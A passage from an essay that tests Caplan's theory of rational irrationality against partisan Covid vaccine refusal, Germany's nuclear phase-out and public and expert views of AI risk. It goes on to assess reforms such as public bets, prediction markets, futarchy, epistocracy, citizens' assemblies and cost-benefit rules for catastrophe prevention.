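| Whole period | 22.1% | 18.5% | 2.8 points |

In the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, Republicans and Democrats died at about the same rate. After vaccines became available to all adults, the excess death rate was 43 per cent higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap was concentrated in counties with lower vaccination rates.

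Almost all of the difference in the two-state study came from Ohio. In Florida it was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The two states record party differently, which may explain part of this. Ohio voters counted as Republicans if they had recently voted in a Republican primary, which committed supporters are more likely to do, while Florida voters only had to register. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. Wallace and colleagues first estimated a larger gap, 10.4 points after vaccines became available, in the working paper *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They had no records of which individuals were vaccinated, and they note that the parties may differ in underlying illness, income or health insurance in ways that mattered more once new variants arrived. Even so, the timing makes differences in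 vaccination the most likely explanation.

Expressive responding can't easily explain the gap in deaths. Someone who tells a pollster that vaccines are useless just to annoy the other party can still quietly get vaccinated. If many Republicans had done that, the gap would not have opened. Robbett and Matthews likewise concluded from their COVID questions that the two parties sincerely disagreed.

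A person has far more to lose by refusing a vaccine than by voting for the wrong candidate. Suppose, as a round figure, that vaccination would have cut an elderly man's risk of death over a year by 1 in 200. At $10 million for a statistical life, that protection is worth $50,000 to him. This is about 300 million times a selfish voter's expected cost from voting the wrong way on a policy worth $10,000 to him. Even if the elderly man thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that the scientists are right, refusing has an expected cost of $1,000.

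Caplan's model allows for people who would give up that much to keep a belief. Cleo gave up $400 to keep a flattering belief about tariffs, and someone who gave up this much by rejecting a vaccine would be more attached to his belief than she was. But that is far from the near-neoclassical demand that made the model attractive, because someone who risks his life for a political belief is no more careful about his own health than about his vote.

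The refusers were a minority, however, especially among those in most danger. According to official counts, which may be a little high, more than nine in ten Americans aged 65 and over had received at least one dose by the end of 2021. If about half of that age group leaned Republican, then even if every refuser was a Republican, at least four in five older Republicans had been vaccinated. Younger adults, who had less to fear from the disease, were much less likely to get vaccinated. So most people acted more sensibly when a mistake could kill them, as Caplan would expect. But older people were also offered the vaccine first and heard more about it from their doctors, so the greater danger may not fully explain the difference between age groups.

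The model can also be defended for the minority in another way. Caplan's five steps require a person to notice that a question is dangerous before he starts to think strictly about it. A man who got his news from people who described COVID-19 as a bad cold might never have reached that point. By the summer of 2021 he had heard such descriptions for more than a year, and his belief that the disease was mild had already lowered his estimate of the risk, so the real danger might not have led him to correct that belief. This defense is plausible, but it weakens the theory. If people respond to the consequences of error that they perceive, and their biased beliefs determine what they perceive, then serious real consequences no longer predict accurate beliefs.

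Plain ignorance explains some of the same facts more simply. A voter who trusts one party's doctors and broadcasters more than the other's will be misled if those sources are wrong, however carefully he thinks and however much he has at stake. But ignorance alone does not explain why trust in a vaccine depended on party. Trump's administration had paid for much of the vaccines' development, and Ohio's Republican governor ran a million-dollar lottery to encourage vaccination. Nothing in the party's earlier positions required Republicans to be sceptical.

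Childhood vaccines fit Caplan's theory better. Where almost every child is vaccinated against measles, an unvaccinated child is unlikely to be exposed to the virus, so the parents can hold a false belief about the vaccine at little risk. Their belief becomes dangerous only as other parents adopt it, and by then it may be part of how they see themselves.

Policy partly followed opinion. In November 2021 Florida restricted employers from requiring vaccination, and other Republican states passed similar laws. But governments of both parties kept supplying the vaccines free. The policy closest to neglect of a hard risk was governments' earlier failure to prepare for a pandemic, which experts had warned of for years. Partisan beliefs about vaccines cannot have caused that failure.

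### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Voters may be too cautious about nuclear power. Reactors produce almost no carbon and little pollution when they run normally, while air pollution from burning coal kills people every year. Nuclear accidents are rare but can be terrible. Experts can estimate the harm from both coal and nuclear accidents, though the estimates for accidents are much less certain because there have been so few.

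Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear plants before 2011. It had also had a strong anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, which grew after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread fallout over much of the country. Around 2000, a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed to phase out nuclear power, but its centre-right successors postponed the closures. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan on 11 March 2011, an estimated 250,000 Germans protested. The government took eight older reactors offline almost at once, and by May it had reinstated the phase-out, with all seventeen reactors to close by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

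Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated that the phase-out cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. That is roughly €36 to €96 a year for each person in Germany. They trained a computer model on hourly records to predict how much each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imported electricity had mostly replaced the lost output. Their 2020 working paper of the same title put the cost at $12 billion a year, so the estimate depends a good deal on method.

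A rough calculation shows how dangerous the reactors would have to be to justify closing them. Suppose a major accident would cost €400 billion, more than twice the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. For the closures to avoid €3 billion a year in expected damage, the reactors would have to have one such accident every 133 years if they stayed open. To avoid €8 billion, they would have to have one every 50 years. The world's reactors have run for around 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents of the worst class, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every thousand years, for an expected cost of €0.4 billion a year. The closures would also save some money on nuclear waste. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of accidents to think the closures worthwhile.

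The public seems to overestimate the risks of nuclear power. Jarvis and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, who found that the average person greatly exaggerates both how likely a nuclear accident is and how many people it would kill. In a 2015 survey, more than 81 per cent of Germans supported the country's nuclear phase-out.

Caplan's theory can accommodate this, since a voter who was wrong about reactors expected to lose almost nothing by it. But it is less clear what she would have enjoyed about the belief. Relief from fear seems unlikely, because the true risk was lower than she believed. A sense of belonging is a more plausible reward for supporters of the Green party, which grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement. But party loyalty can't account for most of the agreement when 81 per cent of a country shares the belief.

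*Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) gives simpler reasons. Many Germans may not know what the phase-out costs, and its benefits are hard to measure. A nuclear accident is also visible, and many Germans remember the fear after Chernobyl, whereas doctors can rarely trace a death from lung disease to a particular coal plant. Closing a reactor removes the danger from that reactor, and few people think about which other plants will run more to replace it. This resembles the honest error that Dal Bó and colleagues found in their experiments.

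Later events support the simpler reasons. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, energy became scarce and expensive. In April 2023, as the last reactors closed, the monthly ARD-DeutschlandTrend poll found that 59 per cent of Germans thought the phase-out was wrong. The chance that any one of them would decide an election had not changed, so a mistaken belief still did its holder almost no harm, but they could now see the cost on their electricity bills.

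The original decision was not necessarily a mistake, though. A German could accept every estimate above and still want the reactors closed because she cares more about a small chance of making a region uninhabitable than about the same expected number of deaths spread across the country. She may also object to leaving radioactive waste to future generations. These are preferences, so economists can estimate their monetary value but cannot show that they are false.

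Policy followed public fear unusually fast here, and ordinary people were harmed in ways they were unlikely to notice. Japan's experience was similar. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that after Japan shut its reactors, electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and deaths in very cold weather increased substantially.

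### AI

Specialists disagree far more about AI than about vaccines or reactors. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer to one question was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 0.38 per cent.

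The superforecasters, who were the least worried about extinction, also expected slower AI progress. They gave only about a 2 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave about 9 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Underestimating progress in mathematics doesn't make either group wrong about extinction, but it is a reason not to treat either group's forecasts as a settled benchmark.

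Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary so widely that an estimate of 1 per cent or 20 per cent is, by itself, almost no evidence of whether a voter is biased. We can still find fault with how people reason. A voter who is certain that AI is harmless, or certain that it will kill everyone, is more confident than the evidence allows. Someone who checks arguments for danger line by line but accepts arguments for safety at a glance is doing what Taber and Lodge's students did, and the opposite would be just as bad. It would also be suspicious if a person's estimate moved whenever their party or employer took a new position.

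A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 found that 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. About 64 per cent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, against 39 per cent of the experts. This resembles the make-work and pessimistic biases that Caplan found in data from a 1996 survey. However, many AI experts work for companies that sell AI, and knowing how to build it does not make them experts on employment. Economists would be a better benchmark for jobs, though their forecasts are also untested.

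Caplan's argument that voters lose little by holding false beliefs applies almost unchanged to AI, since an ordinary citizen's opinion won't affect what the companies build. People with a stake in the industry have slightly more reason to prefer reassuring beliefs. Someone with retirement savings in technology shares would rather not think that the firms are reckless, and even a slight preference may be enough to bias her beliefs when being right has no practical benefit for her.

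The argument extends to people who build AI. Suppose an engineer's work raises the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10 million. If she values her own life at $10 million, her expected loss is one dollar, far less than a day's pay. The expected number of deaths among 8 billion people is 800. Even the head of a company who raised the chance by a full percentage point would have an expected loss of only $100,000, or $1 million if he valued his life ten times as highly, and he might make billions. Influence makes a person's errors more harmful to others, but that person's own expected loss can remain fairly small, which is one answer to the objection that influential people should be the least dogmatic. The argument does not show that such people are deceiving themselves. An engineer may sincerely think that her work makes AI safer, or that someone less careful would otherwise take her place,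 and she may be right.

In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict the data centres that train and run AI systems, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The measures did not address the danger of extinction from AI, and opponents of the data centres complained mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

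A single vote is much more likely to decide a local measure than a presidential election. In a town where 2,000 other people vote and the sides are evenly matched, Ord's minimum gives each voter a 1 in 2,000 chance of being decisive. If the right decision is worth $10,000 to a voter, a wrong vote has an expected cost of $5, about 30,000 times the figure for an average voter in a presidential election. Caplan's theory would therefore predict more careful thinking about a data centre next door than about national AI policy. Local voters could also judge many of the data centre's effects from their own bills and their neighbours' experience.

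A resident who would get the noise and a higher bill, but few of the jobs, can vote against a data centre without being biased. That doesn't make such votes correct, because some voters may have blamed data centres for price rises that had other causes, and residents have little reason to count the benefits to AI users elsewhere.

The local votes are also weak evidence of what Americans think about catastrophic risk. A person may oppose a data centre because of the water it uses without expecting AI to cause serious harm. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer's November 2026 analysis of the midterm elections, concluded that AI had swayed few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, because campaign groups that favoured safety rules had done well and the industry's groups had done poorly.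 If Congress does pass such a law, it will be more because of organised groups and anger about household bills than because a majority of voters has weighed the chance of catastrophe.

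## Ways to make accuracy matter more

A voter who thinks only of herself loses almost nothing by being wrong about national policy on pandemics or AI. Some reformers therefore want people to bet on their beliefs, so that mistakes cost them money. Others would give some decisions to markets, officials, voters who pass a test or citizens chosen by lot. Shulman and Thornley would keep elections as they are but have governments follow a rule about how much to spend on preventing catastrophes.

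### Public bets

People often back away from a confident prediction when someone offers to bet against it. A public bet puts their reputation at stake as well as their money, and makes both sides say exactly what would prove them wrong.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a large bet. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person, after inflation, would grow by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not. Both sides count growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump would not be enough. At these stakes, MacAskill's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20 per cent.

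These stakes are thousands of times larger than the prizes in the survey experiments, and seven years gives people time to look for better evidence. But only five people made the bet. Someone who shares MacAskill's opinion without betting on it still loses nothing by being wrong. Bets can improve public opinion only indirectly, if voters pay attention to the odds that informed people accept.

### Betting on the end of the world

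If humanity dies out, nobody can collect on a bet that predicted it. Caplan (2017) describes how he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI may destroy humanity, solved this problem by having the doubter pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. If any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then, Caplan wins.

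These look like even odds, since Yudkowsky gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it doesn't. But he also has the use of Caplan's money for 13 years. If both men could earn 2 per cent a year after inflation, $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030 without any bet, so Caplan should accept only if he thinks Yudkowsky has a better than 65 per cent chance of having to pay. The break-even chance of doom therefore depends on the return they could earn elsewhere:

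| Yearly return after inflation | Chance of doom at which neither side gains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Caplan sees the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 per cent. The economist Scott Sumner said that, apart from the publicity, it is just a loan. Yudkowsky said the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong opinion. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

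*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Interest matters much less than in the first bet because this one lasts less than four years. At a 2 per cent return, the break-even chance of the world ending is about 46 per cent, so the bet is better evidence of what Colbourn believes than the first was of what Yudkowsky believes.

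Even so, betting does very little to discourage false reassurance about extinction, though it can discourage false alarms. In a bet like this, the pessimist has to pay in 2030 if he is wrong. If Caplan is wrong, he has given up $250 that he had less than four years to spend, and he loses nothing if he would have saved it for retirement.

Caplan also argues that people who really expected AI to kill everyone soon would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is weak evidence that they are insincere. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 20 per cent still sees an 80 per cent chance of having to repay her debts. Even someone nearly certain of extinction may care more about preventing it than about spending money before it happens.

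### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract on a flu pandemic next year sells for 10 cents, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 10 per cent. A trader who thinks it is 15 per cent can buy the contract and expect to make 5 cents. If she believes that only because she likes to, she will lose money on average, whereas a voter's mistaken belief rarely changes an election because so many other people vote.

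Hanson argues in *Futarchy* that people who know little about a subject either stay out of betting markets on it or lose their money and leave. He notes that racetrack odds are more accurate than racetrack experts' forecasts, and that betting markets consistently predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts did. But races and sales reports are frequent, so traders can learn from their mistakes.

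Prediction markets may not need real money to be accurate. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, says that an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago disproved the claim that traders need real money at stake. If he is right, markets may work mainly by pooling what different people know, and the personal consequences of error, which Caplan emphasizes, may explain less of their success than they seem to.

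Markets have more trouble pricing rare dangers. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an engineered virus kills a billion people within ten years. The true chance is 0.1 per cent, but the contract sells for 2 cents. Someone who sees the mistake can pay 98 cents for the opposite contract and collect $1 in ten years, a return of about 0.2 per cent a year. Government bonds would normally pay her more, so she has little reason to correct the price. The price could also be too low, because buyers may doubt that the exchange would survive such a pandemic to pay them. If the contract were on human extinction, nobody would be alive to collect.

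Large stakes can also tempt people to interfere with the event or with reports of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Betting on Democracy* (2026) reports that Americans had staked more than $1.4 billion on the 2026 midterm elections by October, and argues that such markets will be useful guides only if policymakers control insider trading. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) warns that high enough stakes give people reason to corrupt the information they are betting on. Servan-Schreiber lists suspected insider trading on military operations, manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists. Anyone who can make an event happen can buy its contract at 1 cent and be paid a hundredfold, which is a serious objection to an open market on bioterrorism. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency tried to set up a market for geopolitical forecasts, but the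 market was abandoned after an outcry in Congress, where opponents said it could help terrorists.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson would go further and let markets choose policies. In the system he calls futarchy, voters would still decide what the country wants. Their representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which might combine national income with health, leisure and the state of the environment. If betting market prices clearly implied that a proposal would raise expected welfare, it would become law.

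Suppose the proposal is to test sewage for new viruses. In one market, traders bet on how high the welfare measure will be in twenty years if the proposal passes. In another, they bet on how high it will be if the proposal fails. If the price is 103 in the first market and 101 in the second, the proposal passes. The organisers then refund the bets in the second market and settle the first twenty years later. Voters' values would affect the law, but their beliefs about viruses would not.

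Hanson thinks this would help with catastrophes too. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he included insurance against existential risk among the decisions that we arguably make badly because we pool our information poorly. But extinction is the outcome his markets are least able to price, because traders can collect only if they survive. Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises welfare from 100 to 110. If extinction counts as zero, expected welfare is 99, so the country should reject the technology. Traders would still price the proposal at 110, the welfare level if they survive, and it would become law. Representatives could forbid such gambles, but then they would be judging the risk themselves instead of leaving it to the market.

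Markets of this kind can mislead about lesser emergencies as well. *Decision Selection Bias* explains that they estimate how things will go if the government adopts a policy, which can differ from the policy's effect. Suppose a new virus is equally likely to be severe or mild. Closing the borders raises welfare from 60 to 70 if it is severe, and lowers welfare from 100 to 98 if it is mild. On average, closing the borders gives 84 and leaving them open gives 80. But if officials will learn how severe the virus is before they decide, traders will expect them to close the borders only in the severe case. Traders will then price closed borders at 70 and open ones at 100, which makes closing them look harmful. Hanson answers in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he has taken this problem into account since 1999.

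Another difficulty is the long wait for results. In *Hewitt on Futarchy*, Hanson quotes Paul Hewitt, a critic who doubts that traders could forecast national welfare twenty years ahead accurately enough when the decision is made. No government has tried futarchy. Software developers have designed versions for organisations that run on blockchains, where a proposal passes if traders expect it to raise the value of the organisation's own currency. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways to push a worthless proposal through such a market, and concludes that people still have to screen proposals first.

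### Leaving more to ordinary markets

In his 2007 book, Caplan argues that people should settle more questions through markets and fewer through elections, because shoppers bear the consequences of their own mistakes. If the government stopped setting tariffs, for example, someone could buy a good foreign car whatever she believed about trade.

This advice does not apply to a danger that everyone shares. A person can buy a mask or a house on higher ground for herself, but safer laboratories reduce the risk from engineered viruses for everyone. If other people pay for them, she is just as safe without contributing.

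Companies that create the danger have a similar problem. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), a lecture on human extinction, the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh argues that markets reward innovators for likely gains but rarely charge them for unlikely disasters that would hurt other people. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion can earn $1 billion from a technology that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and it goes ahead. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could pay out $10 trillion.

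### Officials, tested voters and citizens chosen by lot

Another way to make errors expensive is to let fewer people decide, so that each of them matters more. Take again the policy that cuts everyone's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, worth about $10,000 to each American and $3 trillion to the country. This table gives the amount that one self-interested person would expect to lose by choosing wrongly:

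| Who decides | Chance that one person's choice is decisive | That person's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| All voters in a presidential election | 1 in 60 million | a sixtieth of a cent |
| The tenth of voters who score best on a test | about 1 in 6 million | a sixth of a cent |
| An assembly of 300 citizens, if every possible split of the votes is equally likely | 1 in 300 | $33 |
| One official | 1 | $10,000 |

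Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). A country might limit voting to people who pass a test, give those people extra votes, or let a council of experts veto laws. As the table shows, a voter who passes the test still loses almost nothing by being wrong. So Brennan's proposals must work by selecting people whose beliefs are already better, rather than by giving anyone a reason to improve their beliefs.

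That might help with trade, where educated people agree more with economists. It is less promising for risks that are hard to judge. Among Taber and Lodge's students, the most knowledgeable were the most biased readers, and Americans who know the most about science are the most divided over climate change, so a test can screen out ignorance without screening out bias. On a question like the danger from AI, where specialists disagree widely, whoever wrote the test would also be choosing the policy by deciding which answers were correct.

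Expert agencies give an individual official far more influence than a voter has. Her own life is at stake along with everyone else's, so a wrong decision could cost her $10,000 in expectation. That is still only one three-hundred-millionth of the cost to the country, and her career may matter more to her. If she allows an experiment and a virus escapes, she may lose her job, but if she bans it, nobody will blame her for the cure it would have found. If the disaster is likely to come after she retires, blame gives her little reason to care either way. Hanson also objects that experts in power might do what is good for themselves, and would soon stop being the people who know most about the subject.

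Influence does not reliably make people think better, either. Porter and Gibbons cite research finding that elected politicians are more prone than ordinary people to some errors of judgement, including being swayed by how a choice is worded.

In 2014 the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposed replacing elected legislatures with assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, with each assembly handling a single subject. His main objection to elections is that powerful interests capture the winners. Assembly members don't have to fund campaigns or flatter voters. They also have time to hear from experts, which helps them correct honest mistakes.

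An expected loss of $33 would be enough to make Bea, who gives up her illusions for ten cents a unit, almost objective. If an assembly member gives strangers even a ten-thousandth of the weight she gives herself, her expected loss from a wrong vote is about $1 million, compared with $5 for an ordinary voter who cares as much. But she may still vote to show which side she is on, as people in Robbett and Matthews's groups of nine seemed to do, and she may be more likely to do so if the public is watching. And because she never faces re-election, nobody can punish her for a bad decision.

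### Writing the decision into a rule

Shulman and Thornley want the government to fund every measure for preventing catastrophes that passes a cost-benefit test. This would extend an existing practice, since American agencies already have to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies paid too little attention to the comparison. The proposal does not depend on anyone having better incentives.

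Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to their package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. A global catastrophe, as they define it, would kill at least 5 billion people out of a world population of less than 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least five in nine. If the package cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that all the benefit comes at the end of the decade and discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves at least $646 billion.

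These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The result depends heavily on how much the package would reduce the risk. With cautious figures for everything else, the package passes the test only if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.06 points. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened, and the analysts who estimate it lose nothing if they are wrong. A government that wanted to ignore the danger could choose a smaller number, but it would have to publish and defend that number, which is harder than leaving the subject out of a speech.

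The case for the pandemic measures has stronger evidence behind it. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad come about once a century, so the risk is about 1 per cent a year. Cutting it to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost. The calculation is based on past events, so a voter can accept it without believing anything about extinction.

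Shulman and Thornley think voters would tolerate such a rule because it asks them to pay only for what benefits them. They think a policy that put the survival of future generations above everything else would soon lose public support, because it could cut pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in risk. They would still let governments spend money on behalf of future people if citizens wanted that. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year for shelters from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

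Most Americans say they want more disaster prevention, so the public might well accept the rule. But Congress decides how much to spend, and legislators gain few votes for preventing a disaster. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest, and they rely on altruists to bring the issue to public attention.

Leigh's lecture suggests several reasons why institutions resist. Future people have the most to lose from extinction, but they cannot vote or pay for protection. Each country benefits from other countries' precautions, so it has a reason to leave the spending to them. Firms earn more by making technology powerful than by making it safe. The probabilities are uncertain enough that governments may underestimate them. People rarely notice successful prevention, and a voter gains almost nothing by studying the subject.

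Only the last of these reasons is about voters' attention, and none depends on voters enjoying false beliefs. Even perfectly informed voters might leave other countries to pay or ignore people not yet born. A cost-benefit rule addresses part of this problem. For example, Shulman and Thornley note that a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

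### Existential risk and the case for experimenting beyond democracy

Porter and Gibbons doubt that reforms within democracy will be enough. They start from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their place in society or their generation. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political rights, including one vote each. Porter and Gibbons reply that such people would also want every earlier generation to have protected them from existential catastrophe. They would know that democratic decisions suffer from ignorance, irrationality and a preference for short-term benefits, so they would have reason not to rule out every alternative to democracy in advance.

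Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know which political system is safest, and they allow that it may be democracy. They compare the choice to betting on a series of horse races. If the only horse you have seen is a colt with three legs in casts, you have reason to doubt it will win every race, even though you know nothing about the others. They would permit experiments with rule by the knowledgeable, assemblies chosen by lot and mixtures of systems, as long as citizens kept their other liberties, such as freedom of conscience.

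Other, milder reforms include an official who speaks for future generations, seats reserved for young legislators, and extra weight for young people's votes. These might make governments look further ahead, but they wouldn't make voters' beliefs more accurate, so a country could make long-term plans based on the same mistakes.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy's collective judgement in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She uses the jury theorem, which applies only if the typical voter does better than a coin toss, and also argues that large, diverse groups can outperform small groups of experts because their members know different things. Porter and Gibbons reply that this second argument also requires a minimum of competence, which they think electorates lack, and that most elections have no measure against existential risk on the ballot.

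Landemore's argument seems stronger for an assembly than for an election. A farmer who has noticed something strange about sick birds can tell the other members of an assembly, and they can ask a virologist. In a general election she can only choose a candidate. If diversity makes groups wise, that is a reason to want more citizens' assemblies, whether or not they replace elected parliaments.

Democracies are richer than dictatorships and less prone to famine. Porter and Gibbons reply that many scholars credit these advantages to liberal institutions, such as secure rights, rather than to elections. They add that outperforming today's dictatorships does not show that democracy would outperform liberal systems nobody has tried. Both points are fair, but those systems have no record to compare with democracy's.

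It is also unclear what the experiments would reveal. If twenty countries tried different systems for fifty years, probably none would suffer an existential catastrophe, and if one occurred, there might be nobody left to learn from it. Porter and Gibbons accept that we can't compare systems by waiting for disasters, and would judge them by how informed, rational and far-sighted their decisions are in general. Researchers could also compare how well each country inspected its laboratories or maintained its stockpiles, but a government can do those tasks well and still miss a danger nobody has thought of.

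An experiment that takes votes away from some citizens may also be difficult to end, because the people most likely to want to end it would have lost their votes. Caplan, though a critic of voters, gave a reason to take this seriously in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. A future regime might avoid both outcomes if it ruled the whole world, leaving no rival to defeat it or show its subjects a better life, and if technology helped it to watch them and manage the succession. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

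Spread evenly, Caplan's estimate is about half a percentage point a century, far below Shulman and Thornley's 17 per cent for other global catastrophes. Both figures are guesses, and Caplan made his for a world in which countries had not begun to abandon equal votes. Porter and Gibbons themselves count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so a reform that protected people from pandemics but made tyranny more likely could leave them in more danger.

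A ruler with unlimited power would have little reason to be accurate either. Stalin could be wrong about wheat at little risk to himself because other people went hungry. A dictator with a private bunker and the first doses of every vaccine could also be wrong about a pandemic at little personal risk. An assembly that only advises an elected parliament poses much less of this danger, since parliament can ignore bad advice and dissolve the assembly.
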